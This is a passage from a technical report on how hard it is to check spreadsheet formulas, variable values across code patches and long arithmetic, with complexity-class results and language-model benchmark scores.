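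Reuse is common too, but much of it is harmless. Tang and colleagues found one cell with about 300,000 dependents. That figure includes indirect dependents, so the first row of a long running balance would count every later row as a dependent. They also describe a column whose formulas all cite one currency rate. If the rate is an input, citing it a thousand times doesn't turn a formula into a circuit, because a formula can repeat its inputs freely. *A Conceptual Model for Measuring the Complexity of Spreadsheets* (2017) found far more references into and out of formula cells in Enron workbooks than in EUSES ones. But reuse makes the full recheck hard only if the chains are also long.

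Real sheets are repetitive as well. The median Enron workbook had 128 formulas but only 14 different ones, since people copy formulas down columns. This repetition helps a grader who recognises a running balance, but doesn't guarantee an easy check, because the sheet in the proof of P-completeness is also one formula copied many times.

OFFSET and INDIRECT can use values elsewhere in the sheet to determine which cell a formula refers to, so a grader may have to calculate those values before knowing what the formula depends on. OFFSET is among the fifteen most used functions in the Enron workbooks, and INDIRECT is among the fifteen most used in EUSES. Both are on Microsoft's list of functions that Excel reevaluates at every recalculation.

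### How well models find spreadsheet errors

Recent tests of language models measure spreadsheet work more broadly, and none of those below varies only the depth of the dependency graph. Several also involve errors that no recalculation would find. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (Thorne, 2025) includes a profit formula that leaves out fixed costs. The cell agrees with its formula, so both the local check and the full recheck would pass. In an example from *MBABench* (2026), someone typed a row of dates that formulas should have calculated from the start date. The values are right, but they won't change if the start date does. By contrast, *Benchmark Dataset Generation and Evaluation for Excel Formula Repair with LLMs* (Singha and Boateng, 2025) collects 618 formulas that produce runtime errors, so the model only has to repair them.

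*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tests a task close to the local check. It gave fourteen models a large US company's balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement, without formulas, and asked whether the figures were consistent. Of the 105 sets of statements, 43 were clean and 62 contained one figure that Panda had changed. The models worked through a checklist before answering, so they were not single-pass graders.

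Nine of the fourteen models flagged at least 95% of the clean sets as wrong. One model flagged no clean sets and found every changed figure. But some changed figures were easy to spot because they weren't rounded like the others, such as $534.66 million among whole millions. When Panda rounded the changed figures to match, that model found only 79.0% of them.

This task is difficult without formulas because a grader can't tell which items belong in a total, even though the arithmetic is easy. Panda wrote an ordinary program to check 15 relationships that held exactly in the clean statements. It raised no false alarms but found only 52.8% of the errors in a larger set. When Panda extended it to 30 relationships, it found every error but also flagged every clean set. Some of the added rules assumed that the visible items made up a whole subtotal, for example that capital expenditure was all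 of the cash spent on investing.

Finding and repairing errors in whole workbooks has proved harder. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) includes 100 debugging tasks on finance workbooks with an average of 21 sheets. Experts planted the errors, and the instructions don't identify the errors or their locations. Repairing a workbook meant changing 657 cells on average.

| Model | Cells correctly repaired | Workbooks entirely right |
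|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.4% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.9% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 8% |

These models worked as agents that could run code and take up to 50 turns, so the limits on single-pass graders don't explain the low scores. In an analysis of Claude Opus 4.6's failures, most came from reading too little of the workbook or choosing the wrong cells to change. The model repaired 86.6% of the affected cells when the error was a wrong sign. For formulas showing an error value such as `#REF!`, which often comes from broken links between sheets, the best score was GPT-5.2's 22.3%.

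Models are also less accurate on complex sheets when they only have to answer questions about them. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on synthetic financial spreadsheets. According to Panda's summary, the accuracy of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 82.4% to 48.6% on the complex ones.

Newer models still make mistakes in this kind of work. *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (Artificial Analysis, August 2026) reported results for 26 models that each attempted 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents five times. Claude Opus 5 did best, answering 54% of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

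## Can a grader follow variable values across a code diff?

A spreadsheet cell has one formula, but many lines of a program can write to the same variable, so a grader of code also has to work out which write came last. The check is shallow if every line names the variable it changes and either gives the new value or adds a fixed amount to the old one. It is NC1-hard if lines can swap the values of five variables, and P-complete if the code can use one value to choose where to read another.

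Programmers usually propose a change as a diff, which marks deleted lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. A patch is a diff to apply to a file.

- Input: a file; one or more patches, in order; and a claim about a variable at a line, such as "`total` is 90 when line 11 runs". Output: yes if the claim is true of the patched file, otherwise no.

### One patch, traced by hand

Suppose a shop's program has eleven lines, and a patch changes the fifth.

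```diff
-saved = list(cart)
+saved = cart
```

The old line copied the list `cart`, while the new one gives the same list a second name, called an alias. The table traces the patched file.

| Line | Code | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `stock = 5` | `stock` is 5 |
| 2 | `price = 8` | `price` is 8 |
| 3 | `fee = 2` | `fee` is 2 |
| 4 | `cart = [3, 1]` | `cart` names a new list, 3 and 1 |
| 5 | `saved = cart` | `saved` names the same list |
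| 6 | `price = 10` | `price` is 10, and the 8 is lost |
| 7 | `stock = stock + 4` | `stock` is 9 |
| 8 | `price, fee = fee, price` | `price` is 2 and `fee` is 10 |
| 9 | `saved[0] = stock` | the list is now 9 and 1, under both names |
| 10 | `total = cart[0] * fee` | `total` is 9 × 10 = 90 |
| 11 | `print(total)` | the program prints 90 |

The claim is true. Before the patch, line 9 changed only the copy, so `cart[0]` was still 3 and `total` was 30. A grader that looked for the last line that changes `cart` by name would stop at line 4 and wrongly reject the claim.

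Software can make the same mistake. *PastaLean* (2026) describes a translator from Python to the proof language Lean. In one example, two names refer to the same counter, and the program adds 1 twice through one name, then reads the result through the other. Python prints 2, but the translator's default mode gives 0 because it treats the second name as a copy. A mode that tracks memory addresses gives 2.

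### Classifying code by its assignments

The table covers straight-line code, which runs each line once from top to bottom. It can also cover a loop if we write out every repetition, but a ten-line file can then become a very long record. We derived the analysis in this subsection and the next two ourselves, except where we cite a source.

| Lines the code may contain | Example | Checking one variable |
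|---|---|---|
| Constants | `x = 4` | AC0 |
| Constants and fixed increments | `x = x + 3` | TC0 |
| Swaps among five variables | `a, c = c, a` | NC1-complete |
| Copies among five variables and a temporary one | `t = a` | NC1-complete |
| Copies among any number of variables | `v812 = v377` | L-complete |
| Logical operations on any earlier variables | `g9 = g2 and g7` | P-complete |

When every write assigns a constant, the grader finds the last write, as in the ticket log. When some writes are increments, it finds the last constant and adds the later increments to it.

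The room swaps can be written directly in Python, with five variables that start as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and one line of code for each swap. The claim "`a` is 1" then means that the person from room 1 is back in room 1. Merrill and colleagues illustrate the idea with swaps in a five-item list and note that such reductions work for evaluating Python.

Many languages have no one-line swap, so programmers write three copies: `t = a`, `a = c`, `c = t`. A thousand room swaps become 3,000 lines. The temporary variable `t` has to be a sixth variable, because copies among only five need just a shallow check, as shown earlier.

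Increments stay easy to follow only if the amount added is fixed. Suppose a diff has two variables that each hold a number from 0 to 4, and two kinds of line, `x = (x + y) % 5` and `y = (x + y) % 5`, where `% 5` gives the remainder after division by 5. Sequences of these lines produce 120 different updates, or 60 if we count two updates as the same when one always gives the negative of the other, modulo 5. By a standard result in algebra, those 60 combine exactly as the even rearrangements of five items do, so following even two variables can be NC1-hard.

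When the number of variables can grow, following a chain of copies such as `b = a`, `c = b` is the same as the arrow problem. If the code also uses logical operations, each result depends on two earlier values instead of one, so the code is a circuit, like a spreadsheet whose formulas share cells.

### When the state decides where a write goes

The value of `i` determines which entry of the list `a` the line `a[i] = 7` changes, so a grader cannot find the last write to `a[2]` just by searching for `a[2]`.

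One layer of this indirection adds only one round. If the code sets `i` only to constants, clerks can find its value at every line in the first round. They then know which entry each write changed, so they can find the last write to `a[2]` in the second round. The job stays in AC0 for any fixed number of layers.

Following variable values gets hard when the names change which objects they refer to. Suppose five names, including `p`, refer to five different lists, a thousand lines swap the names, and the last line is `p[0] = 1`. The code changes the contents of only one list, but finding out which one means tracking the swaps.

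Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, give a short example of code that reads from a list. The code sets `a`, `b` and `c` to 3, 1 and 2, swaps `a` with `c`, and looks up `bits[a]`. A model needs to track the swap to get the index, then look back for the entry. They cite a proof from the Olmo Hybrid work that a model with both attention and recurrent layers can solve the general problem, but that under standard assumptions a model with only one of the two cannot.

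Lookup can replace logical operations altogether. *mov is Turing-complete* (Dolan, 2013) shows that a processor can carry out any computation using only `mov`, an instruction that copies values to and from memory, plus one jump back to the start. To compare two addresses, the program writes 0 to the first and 1 to the second, then reads the first. It reads 1 only if the two addresses are the same, which is known as aliasing. To compute NOT, it uses the bit as an index into a two-entry table that contains 1 and 0.

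The same trick gives a complete logic gate in five lines of Python. Here `x` and `y` are each 0 or 1, and `t` is a two-entry list.

```python
t[0] = 1
t[1] = 0
u = t[y]
t[1] = u
z = t[x]
```

| `x` | `y` | `u` | `t` at the end | `z` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |

The result `z` is 0 only when `x` and `y` are both 1, which makes this a NAND gate. NAND gates are enough to build any circuit, so a circuit of 1,000 gates becomes 5,000 lines with no arithmetic, `if` or logical operators. Checking a claim about the last `z` is P-complete.

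### Stacks of patches

A grader may also receive several patches in a row, where each patch's line numbers refer to the file as the previous patch left it. The grader then has to work out what the final file contains before following any values.

Suppose the file never exceeds 200 lines and the patches only insert and delete lines. The surviving lines then stay in the same order. The updates could be group-like only if some combination of patches moved lines around a loop of positions, such as line 3 to line 5 and line 5 to line 3. That would reverse the order of two lines, which insertions and deletions cannot do. Tracking lines is therefore reset-like, and by the Krohn–Rhodes theorem it needs only memories, so it is in AC0 for any number of patches. This argument does not cover files with no limit on length.

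Moving lines removes this protection. The instruction "move line 2 below line 3" swaps two neighbours, and a sequence of such swaps can put five lines in any order. If the patches identify lines only by position, working out where each line ends up is NC1-hard.

Ordinary diffs avoid the problem because they show a move as a deletion plus an insertion, with the moved text written out. This has the same effect as naming the piece in a chess record. *BDiff* (2025) presents a tool that shortens diffs by reporting moved and copied blocks as single edits. The tool computes these edits from both versions of the file, so anyone with the new version can look up the outcome without replaying the moves.

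### How often the hard patterns occur

Nobody appears to have counted how often real diffs contain long series of swaps, or writes whose target depends on earlier swaps, though researchers have measured several related things.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* includes an analysis of CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python functions, each with an input and its output. For each function, the researchers wrote out the steps executed on that input, with loops unrolled. They measured sensitivity, the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could alter the final output. The scores cluster at the very low and very high ends. The paper connects high sensitivity to updates that count or rearrange, and concludes that such updates matter for understanding natural code.

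But high sensitivity does not mean a program is hard to check. In the paper's test sequences, the median sensitivity was 0.08 when variables were only set or overwritten, 0.76 when they changed by self-reference, and 0.75 when the code swapped them. The measure therefore separates overwriting from the rest, but it does not separate counting, which is shallow, from swapping, which can be NC1-hard. A loop that adds up a list would score very high because every step affects the total. The ranges also overlap, so a single program's score doesn't show whether it belongs with the overwriting sequences. The paper leaves open where such updates arise in natural data.

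Moved lines are better documented. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, traced lines through 588,902 commits, or saved changes, in 120 TypeScript projects. About 1.8 million lines that appeared deleted had moved to another file. Two thirds of these moves came from 0.6% of the commits, each of which moved at least a hundred lines. Gurov's tool did not record moves of unchanged lines within a file, which are the ones that could change the order of its code.

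*Refactoring-aware Block Tracking in Commit History* (2024) tracked 1,280 blocks of code. Of these, 699 moved to another file at least once, but only about 2% of the commits made such a move. So a typical diff moves no blocks to another file, but many blocks move at least once over a long history. Neither study shows how often moves repeatedly reorder five or more lines.

Stacks of patches are common. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study which found that nearly half of the code changes in projects using the review system Gerrit went through more than one round of review. Most of those stacks are probably short, since changes with more than six rounds took an average of 31.3 days to review.

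Swaps in real code can also be easy to check. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) print the main loop of a contest program that reads a string of 0s and 1s and keeps two counters. At each 1, the counters trade values and the second gains 1. At each 0, the first becomes 1 and the second becomes the number of characters read before that 0. A grader can therefore work out both counters from the position of the latest 0 and the number of 1s after it. The program also sums the second counter's values over the whole string. Threshold gates can do all of this, so the check is shallow.

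### Learning to track state from code

Experiments on swaps usually give a model the correct state after every step during training, but ordinary code seldom shows that much. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, instead wrote the swaps as interactive Python sessions, in which occasional `print` commands reveal part of the state. They trained the models with standard next-token prediction.

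The researchers first trained an existing transformer, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, on sessions of 64 commands with five variables. It lost track of the variables as prints became rarer, even at one print per four commands. It did not learn the task when each command could rearrange all five variables at once.

They then trained three models of about 280 million parameters from scratch, on sessions of up to 64 commands with up to eight commands between prints. On sessions of 128 commands with 16 between prints, only a version of DeltaNet, a recurrent model, tracked the variables reliably. The transformer and a more restricted DeltaNet failed.

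The two DeltaNets differ in the range they allow for a number β, which the restricted version limits to between 0 and 1. At each token, the model multiplies its memory by the matrix I − βkkᵀ, choosing both β and the vector k, which has length 1. With k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, this matrix swaps two rows of the memory. With β = 1, it replaces both rows with their average, which destroys the information about which was which. In the successful model, one component of one layer consistently set β close to 2. Limiting β in that component reduced accuracy, while limiting it in any other component had no effect.

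Real code is harder to learn from because a reader can't always see what a line does. Siems and colleagues give the example of `if random() < 0.5: a, b = b, a`, after which either order is possible until a `print` reveals which one occurred. A condition that depends on a settings file or an outside service creates the same uncertainty. The model then has to keep a probability for each possible state. They show that with two natural ways of storing these probabilities, certain sequences of partial reveals repeatedly halve the stored numbers until they round to zero. Their experiments used only artificial swaps.

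Training on real execution records can also help. Chen and colleagues describe a test in which Meta added records of running Python programs to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy at predicting CRUXEval outputs rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, but this did not make it better at repairing real software. After further training, it scored 18.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests such repairs, compared with 18.6% without the records.

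### Predicting values in real programs

Chen and colleagues also tested how well current models follow variable values without running the code. They built 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Each case asks for the final output on a short input and on a longer one, and for the values of several variables during and after a loop. The table shows the percentage of completed answers that were right.

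| Model and reasoning setting | Output, short input | Output, long input | Variables during loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
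| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The rows with little or no reasoning come closest to a single-pass grader, and their scores are far lower. But the test is stricter than grading one claim, because an answer about variables counts only if every value is right. The low scores also don't show that these programs are NC1-hard, since the questions combine ordinary arithmetic, long loops and unfamiliar output formats.

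A yes-or-no question about code can be easier because a model can answer it without following the values. *CodeSense* (2025) found that models were better at saying whether two pointers were aliases than at predicting values in loops. The paper suggests that they match text such as `p=q` to the definition of aliasing in the prompt, a shortcut that would fail if later lines changed where the pointers point. Some open models still scored below 50% on the yes-or-no questions, which is worse than guessing.

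### Reviewing patches

Code review requires more than tracking variables. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested review systems on 174 real changes to Python projects, each with one known defect. The best systems found about a third of the defects. All four models tested did better when they could criticise and revise their own reviews. A reviewer may miss a defect because it lies in code outside the diff or because the author's intention is unclear, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a system tracks state.

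Zheng and colleagues test something closer to stacked patches. Their benchmark has 2,269 review tasks drawn from changes that went through several rounds, and models must report whether each defect is new, still open, resolved or back again. Accuracy fell as the number of rounds grew. Some models lost track of earlier defects, and others confused resolved defects with current ones. If every comment named the defect and gave its new status, the task would be the same as the ticket log, which is in AC0. In practice, the model must also judge whether new code fixes an old defect.

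In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) tested whether a model could tell if two patches for the same bug would pass and fail the same tests. On 200 patches written by an AI agent, each paired with the correct fix, a single call to Claude Opus 4.5 was right 86.0% of the time. Measuring how similar the two texts were gave 73%. When the model could explore the project's files and had to write out what each test would do, it reached 93.0%.

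A diff can mislead even when its variables are easy to follow, as one of their examples shows. Two patches to the web framework Django are meant to print the last two digits of a year. One calls `format(year, "04d")`, which crashes because the file defines its own `format` function that expects a date. With Python's built-in `format`, the two patches would produce the same output.

### What running the code settles

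A grader that can run the patched program doesn't have to follow any swaps. It can check a claim about a variable at a given line by stopping the program there and printing the value. This settles the claim for the input used, provided that the program always behaves the same way on that input and the grader has everything needed to run it. Chen and colleagues produced their answer key this way, after removing two programs whose output changed from run to run.

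Running the project's tests checks only the behavior they cover. Ugare and Chandra call two patches "equivalent modulo tests" if every test gives the same result for both, but the patches may still differ on untested inputs. No program can decide in every case whether two pieces of code always behave alike. Passing tests also don't confirm a claim about a variable unless some test depends on its value. In the shop's program, a test that `stock` ends at 9 would pass both before and after the patch, while a test of `total` would show the change from 30 to 90.

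## Which long calculations are hard to check?

Long numbers and long columns alone don't make arithmetic hard to check. Checking the sum of two million-digit numbers takes only a few rounds, while checking a long product of two-by-two matrices of digits can be NC1-hard. The table lists the proved results. NC, in its last row, is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve in depth at most a fixed power of log n, such as (log n)³.

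| Calculation with numbers of up to n digits | What is proved |
|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | in AC0 |
| Adding n numbers, multiplying two numbers, dividing | in TC0, not in AC0 |
| Multiplying n numbers | in TC0, not in AC0 |
| A savings table with n rows and no rounding | in TC0 |
| A nested expression modulo 5 | NC1-complete |
| A product of n two-by-two matrices modulo 5 | NC1-complete |
| A product of n two-by-two matrices of whole numbers | in L |
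| A power modulo an n-digit number | in P; nobody has placed it in NC |

### Adding without waiting for the carry

On paper, people add from right to left because a carry can travel through any number of columns. What a column does with a carry depends on its two digits. If they add up to 10 or more, the column generates a carry whether or not one arrives from the right. If they add up to 8 or less, it stops any carry that arrives. If they add up to exactly 9, it passes on any carry that arrives. *A Logarithmic-Depth Quantum Carry-Lookahead Adder* calls these cases "generate", "kill" and "propagate". In 52,746 + 31,259, the ones column generates a carry, the tens and hundreds columns propagate it, and the thousands column kills it.

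| Column | Digits | Effect on a carry | Carry arriving | Digit of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 6 + 9 = 15 | generates | 0 | 5 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 = 9 | passes on | 1 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 7 + 2 = 9 | passes on | 1 | 0 |
| Thousands | 2 + 1 = 3 | stops | 1 | 4 |
| Ten thousands | 5 + 3 = 8 | stops | 0 | 8 |

The sum is 84,005. Five clerks can work out the effects at the same time, since each needs only two digits. A carry arrives at a column exactly when some column to its right generates one and every column in between passes it on. *Arithmetic in Log-Depth Circuits* (Viola and Nethaji, 2009) uses this rule to show that addition takes constant depth. For two 1,000-digit numbers, that means testing 499,500 pairs of columns at the same time.

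A column that generates or stops a carry overwrites its value, while a column that passes the carry on leaves it unchanged. The carry therefore behaves like a ticket that log entries can open or close, and checking a sum is in AC0 for the same reason as checking the ticket log.

Adding a long list of numbers requires counting, because a column of many digits can send a large carry to the left. In *More Arithmetic and Fun With Primes*, Barrington and Maciel (2000) handle these carries by cutting the columns into stripes. For a list of 100 numbers, each stripe can be two digits wide. The numbers in one stripe add up to at most 100 × 99 = 9,900, which fits into that stripe and the one to its left. The totals of every other stripe don't overlap, so a clerk can write them side by side as one long number and do the same with the remaining stripes, which leaves two numbers to add. Threshold gates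 can calculate each stripe's total in constant depth, which puts the whole job in TC0.

### Multiplication and division

Long multiplication is a sum of shifted copies, so it is in TC0 too. It can't be in AC0, because multiplication can be used to count ones, and the last bit of the count is parity, which AC0 can't compute. For example, you can count the ones in 1011 by writing its digits in blocks of two, as 01 00 01 01, and multiplying by 01 01 01 01. In ordinary notation this is 1,000,101 × 1,010,101 = 1,010,203,020,201. The middle block of the answer is 03, the number of ones. With wide enough blocks, the same method counts any number of ones.

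Buss (1992) proved in *The graph of multiplication is equivalent to counting* that checking a claimed product is as hard as computing one, up to AC0 reductions. The proof is different from the argument with 120 copies of a checker, which fails here because a product has far too many possible values.

Division took much longer to classify. Allender writes in *The Division Breakthroughs* that from the 1960s nobody knew whether a computer with logarithmic memory could divide, or even convert a number from base ten to base two. Andrew Chiu settled the question in a 1995 master's thesis, but most of the field did not know of it for several years, while Chiu went to law school. In 2001 William Hesse, then a student, proved that division is in TC0, and he, Eric Allender and David Barrington published the full proof in 2002. The *Corrigendum to "Uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for division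 and iterated multiplication"* (2014) retracts part of one corollary but does not affect the result on division.

This relies on a harder theorem, that a product of n numbers is in TC0. The TC0 method finds the remainder of the product modulo many small primes, adding exponents instead of multiplying the numbers in pairs, which would take log n rounds. For example, to find the remainder of 23 × 45 × 67 modulo 7, it starts with the remainders of the three numbers, which are 2, 3 and 4. Every nonzero remainder modulo 7 is a power of 3, and a small table shows that 2 = 3², 3 = 3¹ and 4 = 3⁴. The exponents add up to 7. Since 3⁶ leaves remainder 1, only the remainder of 7 modulo 6 matters, which is 1, so the product has remainder 3¹ = 3. The full product, 69,345, is indeed 3 more than a multiple of 7. If any of the numbers has remainder 0, so does the product.

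By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders modulo enough primes identify the product. Chiu and Hesse removed the obstacle of turning these remainders back into ordinary digits. Division then follows from the series 1/(1 − u) = 1 + u + u² + …, because each power of u is a product of many numbers and the series is a sum of many numbers.

### A savings table

Suppose an account's interest rate varies from year to year, and the owner adds or withdraws money at the end of each year.

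| Year | Multiply by | Then add | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 50 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 1.10 | −10 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 76 | 1,300 |

Each balance depends on the one before, as in a running balance, but here the old balance is also multiplied. The calculation still unrolls. The opening balance earns three years' interest, the first deposit earns two, and so on:

1,000 × 1.05 × 1.10 × 1.02 + 50 × 1.10 × 1.02 − 10 × 1.02 + 76 = 1,178.1 + 56.1 − 10.2 + 76 = 1,300.

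With n rows, starting balance B₀, multipliers r₁ to rₙ and deposits d₁ to dₙ, the final balance is

Bₙ = B₀r₁r₂⋯rₙ + d₁r₂⋯rₙ + d₂r₃⋯rₙ + … + dₙ.

This is a sum of n + 1 products. A TC0 circuit can calculate all the products in parallel and then add them, so the full recheck is shallow for any number of rows. A loan works the same way, with repayments as negative deposits.

Banks round each balance to the cent, so the formula isn't exact. Each rounding changes the balance by at most half a cent, but that difference then earns interest. On a 30-year loan at 0.5% a month, the roundings can add up to about $5. A grader using the formula can therefore reject a final balance that is off by $6, but can't tell whether a difference of a few dollars comes from rounding or from a mistake.

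### Where arithmetic becomes hard

The savings table is a deeply nested expression, ((B₀ × r₁ + d₁) × r₂ + d₂) × r₃ and so on, with only one nested part at each level. If both sides of an operation can contain nested parts, evaluation is NC1-hard, as it was for policy rules, because arithmetic can express the same logic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, x × y is AND and 1 − x is NOT. Finding only the remainder modulo 5 is also in NC1, because we can still split the formula and guess the value of one part, with five guesses instead of two.

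Linking two balances is also enough to make a calculation hard to check. Suppose the bank moves a share of each account into the other every month, so that both new balances depend on both old ones. A two-by-two matrix, which is a table of four numbers, describes one month's rule, and multiplying the matrices combines the months. Unrolling no longer helps, because each entry of a product of n such matrices is a sum of 2^(n−1) products, or 536,870,912 products for 30 months.

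Checking a long product of two-by-two matrices modulo 5 is NC1-complete. It is in NC1 because there are only 625 such matrices, and the product can be computed by merging them in pairs. It is NC1-hard because 120 of these matrices represent the updates that combinations of the code lines `x = (x + y) % 5` and `y = (x + y) % 5` can produce, and those 120 form a group that is not solvable. Modulo 2, 3 or 4, all the groups involved are solvable, so a shallow circuit can do the check.

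Without a modulus, the entries can grow to about as many digits as there are matrices, too many to store in logarithmic memory. Barrington and Maciel describe a method by Lipton and Zalcstein for checking whether such a product is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. The computer multiplies the matrices modulo one short prime, storing only four remainders, then starts again with the next prime. If every prime gives the identity, the true product must be the identity too. In 2000 this method could check a product but not write it out. The later work on division made that possible by showing how to convert the remainders into digits in logarithmic memory.

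For the calculation to be hard to check, the rules also have to vary from month to month. *Low-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits and the Bit-Complexity of Straight Line Programs* (Allender, Balaji and Datta) gives TC0 circuits for powers of a matrix, so a shallow circuit can check two linked accounts whose rule never changes.

A different kind of job is to check a claimed remainder of a^b modulo m, where all three numbers have n digits. The usual method squares a repeatedly and keeps only the remainder each time. A 300-digit exponent takes about 1,000 squarings, one after another. Taking the remainder only at the end is impossible in practice, because if a also has 300 digits, the full power could have about 3 × 10^302 digits.

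Checking a modular exponentiation is in P, but nobody has found a circuit of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth for it, and nobody has proved it P-complete. The case against a single-pass grader is therefore only that no suitable method is known, and it applies only when the exponent is long. Verifying an RSA signature commonly means raising a number to the power 65,537, which takes 16 squarings and one multiplication however long the modulus is, so a fixed number of TC0 steps is enough.

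### Why training can miss a shallow method

A shallow circuit for multiplication exists, but a model has to learn it in training. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. The models wrote each answer starting from the last digit.

| Model | Training | Answers entirely right |
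|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | question and answer only | about 1% |
| 12 layers | question and answer only | about 1% |
| 2 layers | written steps, gradually removed | 100% |
| 2 layers | extra target: the running sums | 99% |

The two-layer model that failed had the same basic design as the two that succeeded, so a lack of layers can't explain the failure. In the successful models, the first layer picked out pairs of digits and stored their products at earlier positions, and the second layer collected the products needed for the next digit.

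The running sum for a digit is the total of the products that belong in its column, plus the carry. For 12 × 34, the running sums from the right are 8, then 4 + 6 = 10, then 3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408. With ordinary training, the models quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later a fourth. They never learned the four in the middle, which depend on the most products. Their error on those digits stopped falling, even with further training. About 81% of individual digits were right even though almost no whole answer was. Training the models to predict the running sums as well brought the error down further.

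Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes that multiplication involves long-range dependencies. Wei wrote the products of all pairs of bits in a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its neighbours. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, the network multiplied every test pair correctly, up to 4,096 bits. Transformers given the same grid learned single updates perfectly but failed when they had to repeat them on larger grids. But the small network needed 4,106 rounds of updates for 4,096 bits. A single-pass grader doesn't get extra rounds for longer numbers, so distant digits remain difficult for it.

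Other step-by-step learners can also handle problems far longer than those they trained on. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) trained controllers on additions of up to 3 digits and multiplications of up to 5 digits. Several runs then handled 5,000-digit additions and 1,000-digit multiplications, though success varied with the training schedule.

As language models get larger, they seem to get closer to using ordinary long multiplication. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) found that small Qwen2.5 models did best on products that appear in their training text, a sign of memorisation. In larger ones, the remaining errors were concentrated in problems with carries, and more of the wrong answers were off by exactly a multiple of ten, up to 100, as happens when a person makes a mistake in long multiplication.

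### Long sums in current models

Models make errors even in addition, the easiest job in the table at the start. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two numbers and write just the answer, with 100 problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell with length for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, and that version still made some errors when it skipped the code or miscopied the result. Several of the models were reasoning models, so they may not have answered in one pass despite the instruction to write just the answer.

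Most errors fell into two groups. A "close carry" error is a missed carry from a column that totals 10, or an extra one from a column that totals 9. A misalignment error shifts one of the numbers by a few places. The two accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Misalignment comes partly from how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, and it did better when the numbers' length was a multiple of three.

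Close carry errors looked largely independent. If a model makes one with probability p at each risky column, it avoids them across k such columns with probability of about (1 − p)^k. A random 100-digit sum has about 19 risky columns, so a model that errs at 1% of them would get only about 83% of those sums right.

By October 2026, the best models had nearly stopped making such mistakes at ordinary lengths. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested models on 220 problems: sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. Models could write up to 32,768 tokens for each. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product right and erred only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, although addition is in the lower class. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers looked just like its correct ones and came well within the token limit.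 Five open-weight models solved between 149 and 199, and they failed mostly because they ran out of tokens. The models reasoned at length, so these scores don't show that they could judge a product in one pass.

An informal test shows the improvement on shorter products. In *LLM Mental Math* (2025), sanand0 gave models seven multiplications, five times each. In May 2025 no model solved the hardest one, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In June 2026 GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 attempts right. The comparison is imperfect because the 2025 answer key was wrong due to JavaScript rounding.

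### Cheap tests for wrong answers

A grader can often catch a wrong product without multiplying the long numbers. The grader picks a small number m, multiplies the remainders of the factors modulo m, and checks that the result has the same remainder as the claimed product. A correct answer always passes, but so does a wrong answer whose error is a multiple of m, which is true of about one in m random errors.

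The best-known version uses m = 9, because a number has the same remainder modulo 9 as the sum of its digits. For m = 11, the checker alternately adds and subtracts the digits, starting from the right. JavaScript displays the product above as 121,932,631,112,635,260, which is 9 too low, so the test modulo 9 misses the error. Modulo 11, both factors have remainder 5, so the product should have the remainder of 25, which is 3. The displayed answer has remainder 5, so it fails the test.

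Real errors aren't random, and the choice of m decides which kinds get through.

| Error | Amount by which the answer is wrong | Modulo 9 | Modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missed or extra carry | a power of ten | caught | caught |
| Two unequal neighbouring digits swapped | 9 × their difference × a power of ten | missed | caught |
| In a sum, one number shifted left by one place | 9 × that number | missed | usually caught |
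| In a sum, one number shifted left by two places | 99 × that number | missed | missed |
| In a sum, one number shifted left by three places | 999 × that number | missed | usually caught |

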